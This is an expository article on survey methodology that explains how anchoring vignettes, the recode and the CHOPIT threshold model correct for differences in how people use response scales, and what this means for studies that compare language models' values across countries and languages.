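# Using anchoring vignettes to compare language models' values across countries and languages

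## Why the same answer can mean different things in different countries

Researchers compare values and political opinions across countries by asking people in each the same survey questions. Most of these questions have a response scale, a set of ordered answer categories such as 1 (no say at all) to 5 (unlimited say). The comparison works only if a 4 stands for the same opinion everywhere, and often it does not. People in different places interpret the questions or use the categories differently, so two countries can differ in their answers without differing in their opinions, and equal averages can hide a real difference.

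In recent years researchers have put the same survey questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to learn which values the answers express, which country's opinions they resemble, and whether they change with the language of the question. Any faults in the survey questions carry over to this work. In political science, King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed using anchoring vignettes to measure and correct one of those faults. These are short descriptions of invented people, whom every respondent rates on the same scale as themselves.

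### Response scales and thresholds

King and colleagues illustrate the problem with age. Suppose an interviewer asks respondents whether they are children, young adults, middle-aged or elderly. Respondents know their exact ages, but they must still choose three thresholds, the values of the underlying quantity (here, age) at which they move from one answer category to the next. People might call anyone over 40 elderly in a country with low life expectancy, but only those over, say, 65 in a country where most people live to 80.

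If a 45-year-old in the first country answers "elderly" and a 60-year-old in the second answers "middle-aged", anyone who sees only their answers would get the order of their ages wrong. Whole countries can be misranked in the same way. A young population with low thresholds can contain more people who call themselves elderly than an old population with high thresholds.

Let Y be the level that a respondent perceives, and τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ the thresholds. The respondent picks the lowest category if Y is below τ₁, the next if Y is between τ₁ and τ₂, and so on up to the highest if Y is above τ₃. The researcher sees only the category. This would do little harm if the researcher also knew the thresholds, because "middle-aged" would then mean an age within a known range, which statisticians can handle. But when thresholds vary between respondents in a way the researcher does not know, each answer mixes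 the respondent's level with their thresholds.

Methodologists call the general problem differential item functioning (DIF). It occurs when respondents with the same actual level of what is being measured answer a question differently because they interpret it or use its categories differently. The term comes from educational testing, where a question has DIF if equally able students have unequal chances of getting it right. Testing specialists adopted it to replace "item bias", which had become politically charged. The oldest remedy is to label the categories with words, such as "strongly disagree" or "a lot". This helps, but respondents still have to decide what "a lot" means.

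### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

A reported age can be checked against a birth certificate, while reported health can be checked only roughly, against life expectancy. When the economist Amartya Sen made that comparison, he found more reported illness in places where people lived longer. In his 2002 example, which King and colleagues quote at length, the southern Indian state of Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longest lives, but also its highest rate of reported illness by a wide margin. Bihar, where lives were short and schools and hospitals were very poor, had one of the lowest rates. Americans reported more illness than Keralites when compared disease by disease. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

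Sen's explanation was that schooling and medical care teach people to recognise a treatable condition as an illness, while people who have neither take it for a natural state. The pattern has persisted for decades. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) examined the government's sample surveys from 1953 to 2014 and found that reported illness was well above the national average in Kerala and far below it in Bihar across the years. In the 2025 survey, 39.7% of people in Kerala reported an ailment in the previous 15 days, against 9.9% in Bihar and 13.1% in India as a whole (Down To Earth, *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people*). Bihar's life expectancy has meanwhile come close to the national average, so Chhattisgarh is now the sharper contrast with Kerala. It has the lowest life expectancy of the larger states, 62.4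 years for men and 67.1 for women (Deccan Herald), and the lowest rate of reported illness that Down To Earth lists, 8.8%.

Part of the gap probably reflects real differences in health, since Kerala's people are older and run a high risk of diabetes and other chronic disease. But age alone cannot explain it. The National Statistics Office's *Survey on Household Social Consumption* (2026) found that 43.9% of Indians aged 60 and over reported an ailment, as did 22.5% of those aged 45 to 59. At those rates, Kerala would reach 39.7% only if at least four-fifths of its people were 60 or over. The rest of the gap comes from some mixture of more disease at each age and a lower threshold for calling oneself ill, and self-reports alone cannot separate the two. The same problem applies to changes over time. The national rate rose from 7.5% in 2017–18 to 13.1% in 2025, which the National Statistics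 Office attributes to better early detection.

There is also evidence against Sen's explanation. If disadvantage dulls the perception of illness, Indians without schooling should report less of it than educated ones. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues tested this in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (2009). In three national surveys from 1995 to 2004, people with no education reported more sickness than people with the most, and the researchers called for a less dismissive view of self-reports. Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar result for social and economic status in the 2014 data, though they also cite a study of Kerala alone in which the highest-spending group was 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest.

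These findings suggest that self-reports carry some information, and they count against a simple version of Sen's mechanism. But they don't show that comparisons between states are valid. People in the same place may share roughly the same threshold for reporting illness, so that the sicker among them report more of it, while the threshold may be lower in Kerala than in Bihar. Answers to a question can therefore rank neighbours correctly but countries incorrectly, and research on national values depends on ranking countries.

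### What can go wrong with a shared question

A comparison can fail in three ways. An example question, from King and colleagues, asks people how much say they have in getting the government to deal with issues that interest them.

- **The concept differs between cultures.** There may be no single thing, "say in government", of which people in both countries have more or less. Where that is so, the researchers concede, no procedure will produce comparable measures, theirs included.
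- **People understand the question differently.** The concept exists in both places, but some respondents think of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections. Each group may report accurately, on a different quantity.
- **People use the answer categories differently.** Two respondents have the same quantity in mind and the same amount of it, and one calls it "some say" while the other calls it "a lot of say".

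Anchoring vignettes correct only for differences in how people use the response categories. King and colleagues assume that the concept has a consistent meaning across cultures and that everyone reads the question in the same way. They argue that vignettes describe concrete behaviour, so careful wording and pretesting can bring readers to agree on what they mean, whereas the categories describe feelings and attitudes, which are much harder to define. They add that it is an empirical question whether correcting for category use is enough.

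In real cases, we can't tell from the answer alone which explanation applies. A man in Bihar who reports no illness may regard a bad back at sixty as part of ageing rather than ill health. He may think the interviewer is asking about fevers. Or he may understand the question and think of his back, but not find the pain bad enough to mention. Vignettes would help only in the last case. Much also depends on the wording of the survey. Up to the late 1950s, according to Srinivasan and colleagues, Indian surveys counted people as ill if they had spent at least 24 hours in bed or could not carry on their normal activities. Later rounds counted anyone who felt ill. The older definition left respondents less room to set their own threshold, but it missed every illness that people work through.

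### Where the questions for language models come from

Researchers who study language models mostly borrow their questions. Libovický's *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) tabulates 25 studies, 22 of which required the model to answer in fixed categories or scores. Nine of the 25 drew on the World Values Survey, which has run in waves since 1981 and covered more than 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. The European Social Survey covers fewer countries but runs more often. Since it was established in 2001, its interviewers have met new samples face to face every two years in more than thirty nations, according to *About ESS*.

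Other studies use frameworks that condense many answers into a few scores. The Inglehart-Welzel axes, which the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains, place each country on two scales, from traditional to secular-rational values (how large a role religious doctrine plays) and from survival to self-expression values (how freely people plan their lives apart from obligations to kin). Geert Hofstede derived his dimensions of national culture, including power distance and individualism, from about 117,000 questionnaires completed by IBM employees, according to the Geert Hofstede exhibition. He found the clearest patterns in country averages, so his dimensions describe societies rather than individuals. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten basic values, such as security and self-direction, and arranged them in a circle with compatible values side by side and conflicting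 ones opposite each other. The Political Compass, an online test from 2001, combines an economic axis from left to right with a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. It has a scoring key but no national samples for comparison.

### Three comparisons and what each requires

One common design puts the same questions to one model in several languages and treats differences in the answers as differences in the values the model expresses. This works only if the translated questions ask about the same thing and the model uses the same thresholds between points on the response scale in every language. Researchers can do a lot to improve the translations. Libovický, who worked in English, German and Czech, had native speakers correct machine translations against the official versions of the World Values Survey. But better translations don't make the thresholds match. If the model's use of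 a ten-point scale follows the habits of the text it learned from in each language, the same position could come out as a 7 in English and a 5 in Czech.

In another design, the researcher gives the model a country prompt, which tells it to answer as a person from a named country would. Comparing the roles with each other requires the same thresholds in every role, but comparing each role with its own country's survey requires the model to adopt that country's thresholds. No model can do both if the countries' thresholds differ. For example, a model that matched the health surveys exactly when answering as people from Kerala and Bihar would still make Bihar look like the healthier state.

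Comparing a model with human reference data, the answers that people gave in national surveys, requires the strongest assumptions. The questions must be the same, the answer categories must have the same meaning, and the answers must relate to the underlying value in the same way in the model as in people, a property called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give two reasons to doubt that this property holds. Test developers calibrate a test on a defined human population, such as English-speaking adults, to which a model does not belong. The trait being measured is also an abstraction from how people live and behave, so it may have no counterpart in a model.

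Their main examples are tests of personality and intelligence, and the objection applies less strongly to a modest use of opinion surveys. A researcher who reports only that a model's answers are closer to the American average than to the Iranian one has not attributed a trait to the model. The objection applies once the researcher claims that the model holds American values.

Even the modest finding calls for caution, because a model that habitually chooses middling answers will look human. On a scale from 1 to 5, human averages often lie near the middle (between 2.89 and 3.66 in a personality sample that Sühr and colleagues cite). The models and the humans may also have answered slightly different questions. To keep models from refusing, Libovický dropped items on income, health and personal experience and reworded others, for example by changing "your life" to "human life". The models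 therefore answered about people in general, while the Americans had answered about themselves.

The results depended heavily on the settings. Libovický tested four small open models from 2023 and 2024, rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, and calculated the average squared gap between model and population. Between national populations, this gap ranged from 0.009 (United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran). A model from the French company Mistral came within 0.022 of the Americans when it reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled many conversations. When it reasoned first but always produced the most likely next word, the gap was 0.188, nearly three times the gap between Germany and Iran. The close match in averages did not extend to which answers tended to go together. For example, support for a larger role for religion might go with the view that mothers of young children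 should stay at home. On a measure of how far two such patterns differ, national populations differed from each other by between 0.64 and 0.95. The Mistral model differed from the Americans by 1.62, even in the setting that brought its averages closest to theirs.

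## Writing vignettes and recoding the answers

Anchoring vignettes describe invented people whose circumstances are the same for every respondent. If two respondents rate the same person differently, King and colleagues attribute the difference, apart from random error, to how the respondents use the response categories, and they use it to adjust the respondents' self-ratings. The simplest version of the method needs no statistical model. The researcher replaces each respondent's self-rating with its position among the ratings that the same respondent gave to the people in the vignettes.

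### Five people without clean water

The vignettes of 2004 concern political efficacy, the political scientists' term for how much say people have in government. All five people lack clean drinking water, and they differ in what they can do about it. From most say to least, they are:

1. Alison, who with her neighbours supports an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the water. So many people in the area agree with them that the candidate looks certain to beat the incumbent.
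2. Imelda, who is collecting signatures with her neighbours for a petition. They will hand it to every political party before the election.
3. Jane, whose government has put an industrial plan ahead of clean water. An opposition party promises to act, but she sees no point in voting for it because the government is sure to win.
4. Toshiro, whose local leaders could solve the problem but have said that industrial development matters more for now.
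5. Moses, who cannot vote and believes that nobody in the government cares. He suffers in silence and hopes for better.

The interviewer asks how much say each person in the vignettes has in getting the government to address the issues that interest that person, and asks respondents the same question about themselves. Respondents' answers about themselves are the self-assessments, which the researcher wants to correct. Every question uses the same five categories: no say at all (1), little say (2), some say (3), a lot of say (4) and unlimited say (5).

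King and colleagues point out that the corrected answers measure only what the vignettes describe, which here is roughly influence through elections. Measuring the influence respondents have through the courts or the newspapers would require another set of vignettes.

*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide from the developers of the method, advises writers to describe the person's level of the quantity in concrete terms and to omit age, occupation and anything else that might make the person seem unlike the respondent. Where possible, the interviewer changes the names to suit the respondent's sex and culture. The developers found that asking respondents to imagine themselves in the situation ("suppose you were paralysed") works badly, because people in many cultures answer superstitiously or too optimistically when they have to imagine misfortune happening to them.

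A vignette can be concrete without specifying every detail. The vignettes in *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* gave their characters common Swedish names and covered fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life, but named no disease. The study followed earlier work by Grol-Prokopczyk, according to which vignettes about particular diseases are more likely to break the method's assumptions. Readers may differ in how severe they take a named disease to be.

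The vignettes also have to describe levels close to the respondents' own. The guide gives the example of asking how mobile someone is who runs 500 miles in a day. Researchers learn nothing from this vignette, because everyone places themselves below that person. In their surveys for the World Health Organization, which covered a large part of the world's population, the developers usually used five to seven vignettes and sometimes as many as twelve. They expect that a survey within a single culture could use many fewer.

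### Response consistency and vignette equivalence

The correction depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each respondent uses the answer categories in the same way for themselves and for the people in the vignettes. Respondents may differ from each other to any degree in how they use the categories. King and colleagues give the example of respondents who feel inferior to the people described, and so require more influence for themselves than for Alison before calling it "a lot of say". These respondents would rate themselves too low relative to the vignettes, so the correction would also place them too low.

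Vignette equivalence means that all respondents see the same level of the same quantity in a given vignette, apart from random error. It fails if the wording of one vignette makes some respondents think of personal connections instead of elections. For example, Toshiro's story mentions local leaders who could act. A reader used to approaching such people privately might think he is better placed than Jane, who has only a vote with no hope of success.

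*Anchoring Vignettes* writes a self-assessment as A + D, where A is the respondent's actual level and D is the effect of how the respondent uses the categories. Because the person described in a vignette is the same for all respondents, their ratings of it differ only because of D, and subtracting D from the self-assessment leaves A. If response consistency fails, the effect is Dₛ for the self-assessment and Dᵥ for the vignettes, and the subtraction leaves A + (Dₛ − Dᵥ). This is still an improvement on the raw self-assessment if Dₛ − Dᵥ is closer to zero than Dₛ, which holds whenever Dᵥ has the same sign as Dₛ and is less than twice as large.

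The developers expect this to be the normal case, because the same person with the same habits answers both questions. This argument is persuasive for a general habit, such as avoiding the ends of a scale, but weaker for modesty, which affects only what people say about themselves. Psychologists have long found that people judge themselves and others differently. According to the guide, this is mainly because they know less about others, whereas a vignette supplies everything they need to know. But a respondent who knows everything relevant about Alison can still judge herself by a stricter standard. Researchers have developed several tests of whether the two assumptions hold.

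### The recode

Suppose there are J vignettes, and a respondent rates them in the expected order without ties. Call the ratings z₁ < z₂ < … < z_J, from the lowest vignette to the highest, and the self-assessment y. The recoded answer C is:

- 1 if y < z₁ (below the lowest vignette)
- 2 if y = z₁ (level with it)
- 3 if z₁ < y < z₂ (between the lowest and the next)
- 4 if y = z₂, and so on up to
- 2J if y = z_J (level with the highest vignette)
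- 2J + 1 if y > z_J (above it)

An answer can tie with a vignette, fall between two neighbouring vignettes, or fall below or above all of them. Each of these positions gets its own code, so three vignettes give seven codes. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, a comparison between countries, used three vignettes in this way to convert answers from a five-point scale to a seven-point one.

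King and colleagues illustrate the recode with two respondents and three of the vignettes, Moses, Jane and Alison. They draw the ratings as marks on a line, without numbers. The same pattern on a scale from 1 to 10 might look like this:

| | Moses | Jane | Alison | Self-assessment | Recoded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Respondent 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

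Respondent 1 reports having more say than Respondent 2, rating herself 6 to his 5. But she puts herself below Jane, who thinks her vote is futile, while he puts himself above Jane. Since Jane's situation is the same in both interviews, Respondent 2 has more say by this common standard. If we stretch his scale until his ratings of Moses, Jane and Alison line up with hers, his rating of himself is higher than hers.

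The recoded answers are only ordered categories. A respondent who moves from 3 to 5 crosses from one side of Jane's vignette to the other, and the size of that step depends on where the researcher placed the vignettes. This makes a country's average code hard to interpret, and King and colleagues compare whole distributions instead.

A short response scale also limits the recode. The example above could not occur with the five categories of the efficacy question. Respondent 1 needs two free categories above her own answer, for Jane and Alison, so she can answer 3 at most. Respondent 2 needs two below his, so he must answer at least 3. With five categories, the recode can at best separate two people who both answered "some say". Using all five vignettes is more limiting still. A respondent who gives them five different ratings uses the whole scale, so the self-assessment must match one of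 those ratings.

### China and Mexico

King and colleagues tried the method in surveys completed in June 2002 for the World Health Organization, with 430 respondents in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. They had no independent measure of political efficacy, but they thought it was obvious that Mexico should rank above China. Mexican voters had recently voted out a party that had governed for 71 years (King 2013, *What to do about Biases in Survey Research*), in an election that observers widely declared free and fair. Nothing comparable had happened in China, which had only limited forms of local democracy.

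In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say in government than the Mexicans did. Recoding the answers against the vignettes reversed the order. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents fell at the bottom of the recoded scale because they rated their own say below that of Moses, a vignette character who cannot vote and suffers in silence.

An example with two respondents shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a woman in China says that she has little say (2) and rates Moses and everyone else in the vignettes as having at least some say (3 or higher). Her code is 1. A man in Mexico says that he has no say at all (1), gives Moses the same rating, and rates the other four higher. His code is 2. Her code is lower than his, even though she chose a higher category, because she rates herself below Moses and he rates himself level with Moses.

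This is good evidence that the raw comparison was misleading, but it does not prove that the corrected one is right. The surveys were pretests, so the results compare the people interviewed rather than the two nations. The researchers also judged the correction by whether it fit their own knowledge of the two political systems, which is a weaker test than checking it against a measurement.

The reversal could be false only if the Chinese respondents judged themselves more harshly than the people in the vignettes, or credited those people with more influence than the Mexican respondents did. For instance, a Chinese reader who trusts the state to bring water to Moses eventually might think he has more say than a Mexican reader would. People under an authoritarian government might also exaggerate their own influence out of caution while rating invented people frankly. That would violate response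 consistency, but it would strengthen the result, since their actual position among the vignettes would be even lower than the recode shows.

### Ties and misordered vignettes

The recode assumes that respondents rate the vignettes in the expected order and give each a different rating, but many do not. They may see no difference between Toshiro and Moses, have too few response categories to express one, or rate Moses above Toshiro. A respondent who rates herself below all the vignettes still gets code 1, whatever their order. But when a respondent's own rating falls among the tied or misordered ones, more than one line of the recode applies.

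King and Wand (2006), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed ways to analyse such cases. The rule is to find every condition that is true of the respondent and to record the range from the lowest matching code to the highest. With two vignettes, three answers can fall into thirteen different patterns. Five of them have the vignettes in the right order and give the codes 1 to 5. The other eight, with Moses as the vignette that should be lower and Alison as the one that should be higher, are:

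| Pattern of answers | Recoded answer |
|---|---|
| Self < Moses = Alison | 1 |
| Self = Moses = Alison | 2 to 4 |
| Moses = Alison < Self | 5 |
| Self < Alison < Moses | 1 |
| Self = Alison < Moses | 1 to 4 |
| Alison < Self < Moses | 1 to 5 |
| Alison < Self = Moses | 2 to 5 |
| Alison < Moses < Self | 5 |

In the sixth row, the respondent is below Moses, which means code 1, and above Alison, which means code 5. This range covers the whole scale, so the answers contain no information about her position.

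To draw a distribution for a country, the researcher must decide how to handle respondents coded as ranges. *anchors*, an article by Wand, King and Lau on the software for the method, compares four options. One is to drop these respondents, which is safe only if they are a random selection. Another is to split each of them equally over the codes in the range, so that someone coded 2 to 4 counts as a third of a person at 2, 3 and 4. King and colleagues did this in 2004, and King later called it "wrong, but simple". Splitting flattens the distribution, most of all in the country with the most ties.

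King and Wand's own proposal, the censored ordered probit, uses what the researcher knows about each respondent. An ordered probit is a regression for ordered categories. It estimates the probability of each code for a person with given characteristics, such as sex, age and education. The censored version can also be fitted to respondents whose code is known only as a range. The researcher then divides each of these respondents among the codes in her range, in proportion to the estimated probabilities. If her range is 2 to 4 and the model gives people like her probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 for those codes, she counts as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 of a person at them. The accuracy of the division depends on how well the background variables predict the codes, and King's slides include a set of questions about pain, asked in China, for which these variables were of no help.

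The last option is a worst case. The researcher gives each uncertain respondent a single code from that respondent's range, choosing codes so that as many people as possible share the same ones. If two countries still differ, the difference does not depend on a favourable treatment of the ties.

### Choosing informative vignettes

Since vignettes take up interview time, and since each additional one creates more chances for ties, a researcher needs some way to tell which are worth keeping. King and Wand measure this by how evenly a set of vignettes spreads the respondents over the codes. If pⱼ is the share of respondents with code j, the measure is the entropy

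H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂ⱼ₊₁ ln p₂ⱼ₊₁), with J vignettes and 2J + 1 codes.

The entropy H is zero when everyone has the same code, because the vignettes then don't distinguish between respondents. Its maximum is ln(2J + 1), when all codes are equally common. King recommends pretesting many vignettes, calculating H for every possible subset, and choosing one for the main survey by weighing H against the cost of the questions. When there are ties, the worst-case assignment of codes gives a minimum entropy, which is the amount of information certainly in the data. The regression also gives an estimate of H, but this can make a bad set of vignettes look good, because the regression may spread tied respondents evenly across the codes and make the codes seem more informative.

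Wand and colleagues give an example with 3,500 respondents from several regions, including East Asia and Oceania, and six vignettes about freedom to criticise the government. Kay and Michael are at the free end. Kay publishes criticism in newspapers and sees little risk in it, and Michael speaks openly although he knows people frown on it. Bob writes to newspapers under a false name. Connie, whose friend was arrested, keeps quiet in public, and Vito confides only in family and close friends. Sonny does not dare to speak even at home.

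Respondents often disagreed with the researchers about this order. About 32% rated Michael as freer than Kay, 24% rated Kay as freer, and the rest rated them equal. They also rated Vito as freer than Connie more often than the reverse. Only 773 respondents used at least two categories and never contradicted the intended order. After Wand and colleagues swapped both pairs, that number rose to 1,246, but 2,021 respondents still contradicted the new order at least once. Another 233 gave all six characters the same rating.

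Researchers may adopt the respondents' order in this way, as long as they apply the same order to everyone. But a disagreement deserves a closer look first, particularly in a translated survey. If respondents reverse two vignettes in one language but not in another, the translation may have changed the story, and no common order will fix that.

The entropy calculation shows that some vignettes add little information. With the vignettes Michael, Kay, Bob and Sonny, 1,013 of the 3,500 respondents had a range instead of a single code, and the minimum entropy was 1.902. Dropping Michael cut the number of ranges to 532 but lowered the minimum entropy only to 1.845. Bob alone gave a minimum entropy of 1.044, more than Michael and Kay together (0.920). Michael and Kay are so close to each other that many respondents tied or reversed them. King reports a similar finding from questions about sleep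 in China, where one vignette could be more informative than three.

The choice of vignettes also affects how much the results depend on the treatment of ties. When Wand and colleagues used all six vignettes, the four treatments gave quite different results for East Asia and Oceania. With only Kay, Bob and Sonny, the results were nearly the same, except in the worst case, which put more of the respondents from Oceania in one of the codes. A researcher who has to defend a ranking of countries may well prefer the smaller set, even though it makes coarser distinctions.

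### Whether to ask the vignettes first

For several years the developers advised interviewers to ask for the self-assessment first and then present the vignettes in random order. *Anchoring Vignettes* explains both parts of the advice. Respondents who see the vignettes in order of severity tend to put one in each category or feel bound by their first rating, so they stop using the scale as they would for themselves. The developers also thought that reading the vignettes first would influence the self-assessment, and that the effect would depend on which vignette came last. For example, respondents who have just read about Moses may feel more powerful than they otherwise would.

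Hopkins and King (2010), in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, tested whether vignettes should come before or after self-assessments, using randomised experiments in a national telephone survey and a separate online survey. They found that reading the vignettes first primed respondents to define the response scale in a common way. They consider this priming useful because vignettes show respondents what the researcher means by the question better than a short phrase such as "say in government" can, which makes the self-assessments more comparable even before recoding.

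The experiments reverse the earlier advice. Random order is still needed because the last vignette may affect the answer that follows. Randomising prevents this effect from favouring one country over another, though it doesn't remove the effect from any one interview. Later researchers have adopted the new sequence. In *The association between depressive symptoms and self-reported sleep difficulties among college students*, for example, students rated five vignettes about sleep from 0 to 100 before rating their own sleep, and the study cites Hopkins and King as the reason.

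Asking the vignettes first makes the self-assessments harder to compare with older data. Most national surveys had no vignettes, so respondents interpreted the scale on their own. Vignettes clarify the question, and a difference between the new answers and the old ones may come from that clarification. A researcher who wants to ask the vignettes first but also needs to compare with older surveys can randomly assign half the respondents to each order and use only the half who assessed themselves first for that comparison.

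Hopkins and King also tested asking respondents to compare themselves directly with the people in the vignettes, which would make the recode unnecessary. The answers were inconsistent, and Hopkins and King judged them considerably less informative than separate ratings. King and colleagues had a similar problem in 2004 when they asked respondents to pick the vignette closest to their own situation, because people struggled to remember all the vignettes and judge them at once. With separate ratings, respondents think about one person at a time and the researcher makes the comparison.

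The recode requires every respondent to rate the vignettes, which makes it expensive in a large survey. The threshold model, which King and colleagues proposed alongside the recode, needs vignette ratings from only some respondents but relies on further assumptions.

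## Estimating where each group's categories begin

The recode keeps only the order of a respondent's answers. The threshold model of King and colleagues instead uses the vignette ratings to estimate where each kind of respondent moves from one category to the next, and then infers their actual levels from the self-assessments. The model treats ties and reversals as partly the result of random error.

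### Two vignettes and no error

A simplified case shows how the correction works. Suppose that answers can take any value on a continuous scale, that nobody makes mistakes, and that everyone rates two vignettes. Each respondent has a personal starting point a and a personal stretch b, so someone whose actual level is μ gives the answer

y = a + bμ.

Under response consistency, the same a and b apply to the vignettes. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the actual levels of the two people described, their ratings are z₁ = a + bθ₁ and z₂ = a + bθ₂. Political efficacy has no natural zero or unit, so the researcher can set the lower vignette at 0 and the higher one at 1. Then z₁ = a and z₂ = a + b, and solving for μ gives

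μ = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁).

If a woman rates herself 4 and the two vignettes 2 and 5, her level is (4 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 0.67, two-thirds of the way from the lower vignette to the higher one. If a man rates himself 3 and the same vignettes 1 and 3, his level is (3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1.0, which equals the higher vignette and is above the woman's level even though he rated himself lower.

Unlike the recode, this formula gives distances. King and colleagues modelled it on Aldrich and McKelvey's 1977 method for placing voters and candidates on a common scale. The formula is too sensitive to rating errors for real surveys. If the man had carelessly rated the higher vignette 4 instead of 3, his level would have been 0.67, the same as the woman's. The formula also treats all steps between categories as equal in size.

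### The equations

The full model, which researchers often call CHOPIT (for compound hierarchical ordered probit), allows for random error and for steps of different sizes. For one survey question it consists of these equations:

| Part of the model | Equation |
|---|---|
| Respondent's actual level | μ = Xβ + η |
| Respondent's perceived level | Y = μ + random error with variance 1 |
| Self-assessment | category k if Y lies between τₖ₋₁ and τₖ |
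| First threshold | τ₁ = γ₁V |
| Each later threshold | τₖ = τₖ₋₁ + exp(γₖV) |
| Perceived level of vignette j | Zⱼ = θⱼ + random error with variance σ² |
| Rating of vignette j | category k if Zⱼ lies between τₖ₋₁ and τₖ |

X stands for the characteristics that affect the actual level, such as country, age and schooling, and β for the size of their effects. The term η covers all other differences between people's actual levels. Researchers can estimate it only if the survey has several questions about the same concept, and otherwise they leave it out. All the errors follow a normal distribution, so people perceive their own level correctly on average, but not on every occasion.

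V stands for the characteristics that affect the thresholds, and it may contain the same variables as X. The model represents differential item functioning by allowing thresholds to differ between people with different values of V. Each threshold after the first equals the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive, so the thresholds always increase.

Vignette equivalence is the assumption that θⱼ has the same value for every respondent. If readers in one country saw more influence in Jane's story than readers in another, θ would have to vary by country, and the model does not allow that. Response consistency is the assumption that the same coefficients γ determine the thresholds for self-assessments and for vignettes.

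The shared coefficients also mean that only a subsample of respondents needs to rate the vignettes. The researcher estimates both halves of the model together, choosing the values that make all the observed answers most probable. The vignette ratings show how thresholds depend on country, age or schooling, and the researcher can then apply this result to people with the same characteristics who never saw a vignette. According to *Anchoring Vignettes*, a survey could give each of four vignettes to a quarter of the respondents, which would lengthen the average interview by one question. The saving depends on having variables that predict the thresholds, and without them the researcher should give the vignettes to everyone.

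### Why the model needs a vignette

Without vignettes, we can't tell a high level from low thresholds. A respondent chooses the lowest category when Y is below τ₁, and the probability of this depends only on the difference τ₁ − μ. The probability of every other category also depends only on the differences between its thresholds and μ. If everyone's level and thresholds in a country were all one unit higher, the country's answers would not change.

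Peracchi and Rossetti (2013), in *The heterogeneous thresholds ordered response model*, show the problem by counting unknowns. They take a question with three categories, and so two thresholds, and a single characteristic, such as which of two countries a person lives in. The level has an intercept, a country effect and an error variance, and each threshold has an intercept and a country effect. That makes seven unknowns. The researcher can fix two by choosing a zero and a unit for the scale, which leaves five. The answers supply only four numbers, which are the shares of people below the first and second thresholds in each country, so they cannot determine all five unknowns.

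A vignette adds four numbers, the corresponding shares of its ratings, and seven unknowns, five of which the two assumptions remove. Response consistency makes the vignette's four threshold coefficients equal to those of the self-assessment, and vignette equivalence sets the effect of country on the vignette's level to zero. Including the self-assessment, there are then eight numbers to determine seven unknowns. A second vignette raises the surplus of numbers over unknowns from one to three, and a third to five.

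In Peracchi and Rossetti's version, V affects every threshold linearly. The original version uses exponentials, which may make it possible to compute estimates even without vignettes, but these estimates depend entirely on the curvature of the exponential function, and King and colleagues call them dubious. Another way to estimate the thresholds without vignettes is to assume that some characteristic affects the thresholds but not the level, or the reverse. That doesn't help in comparing countries, since country may well affect both.

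Ordinary ordered probit avoids the problem by assuming that everyone has the same thresholds. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a way to check a single question for differential item functioning, using only the answers and the respondents' group. This may detect when one group's thresholds are spaced differently from another's. But no method can detect an equal shift in all of a group's thresholds from the answers alone, because a difference in the group's underlying level of what the question measures would produce exactly the same answers.

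Tests with many questions have the same problem. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods, explains that they need some restriction to put groups on a common scale. This is often a set of questions assumed to work the same way in every group, and the choice of questions affects the estimated difference between the groups. In the threshold model, the vignettes provide the common scale, so the estimates depend on them in the same way.

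### China and Mexico with the threshold model

King and colleagues applied the threshold model to the surveys of political efficacy in which the recode had reversed the order of China and Mexico. They first ran an ordinary ordered probit that controlled for age, sex and years of education. The coefficient for China was +0.670 (standard error 0.082), in units of the standard deviation of the error in perceived level, which puts China well above Mexico. In the threshold model the coefficient was −0.364 (standard error 0.090), which puts China below Mexico. The difference is a little more than half the estimated distance between the lowest vignette, Moses, and the highest, Alison, which is 0.663.

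The coefficient changed sign because the thresholds differ. The first threshold, between "no say at all" and "little say", was 1.059 lower in China. The published coefficients can be used to work out the whole set of thresholds for one kind of person. For a woman of 40 with eight years of schooling, they come to approximately:

| | Mexico | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual level | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Threshold from "no say at all" to "little say" | 0.55 | −0.51 |
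| Threshold from "little say" to "some say" | 1.23 | 0.07 |
| Threshold from "some say" to "a lot of say" | 1.84 | 0.93 |
| Threshold from "a lot of say" to "unlimited say" | 2.10 | 1.42 |
| Probability of answering "no say at all" | 51% | 25% |
| Probability of answering "some say" or more | 24% | 53% |

The Chinese woman has less say than the Mexican woman, but she needs much less of it before she calls it "some say", so she is more than twice as likely to give that answer or a higher one.

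The effect of education hardly changed (0.020 per year of schooling in both analyses), as we would expect if people with more and less schooling mostly use similar thresholds. In other data, the correction can matter within a population too. *Specification and testing of hierarchical ordered response models with anchoring vignettes* (Greene, Harris and colleagues, 2020) analysed reports of pain by 3,802 people aged 50 to 80 in eight European countries. Men reported less pain than women, and the coefficient for men went from −0.164 in ordered probit to −0.244 in the threshold model.

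King and colleagues take some reassurance from the estimated levels of the five vignettes, which came out in the intended order although the model does not impose one: Alison 1.28, Imelda 1.20, Jane 0.85, Toshiro 0.80 and Moses 0.62. The evidence is good for the gap between the top two and the bottom three, but weaker for the order of neighbours such as Jane and Toshiro, who are only 0.05 apart. The random error in a single rating has a standard deviation of about 0.79, which is larger than the distance from Moses to Alison, so many respondents will tie or reverse the vignettes even if they all understand the stories the same way.

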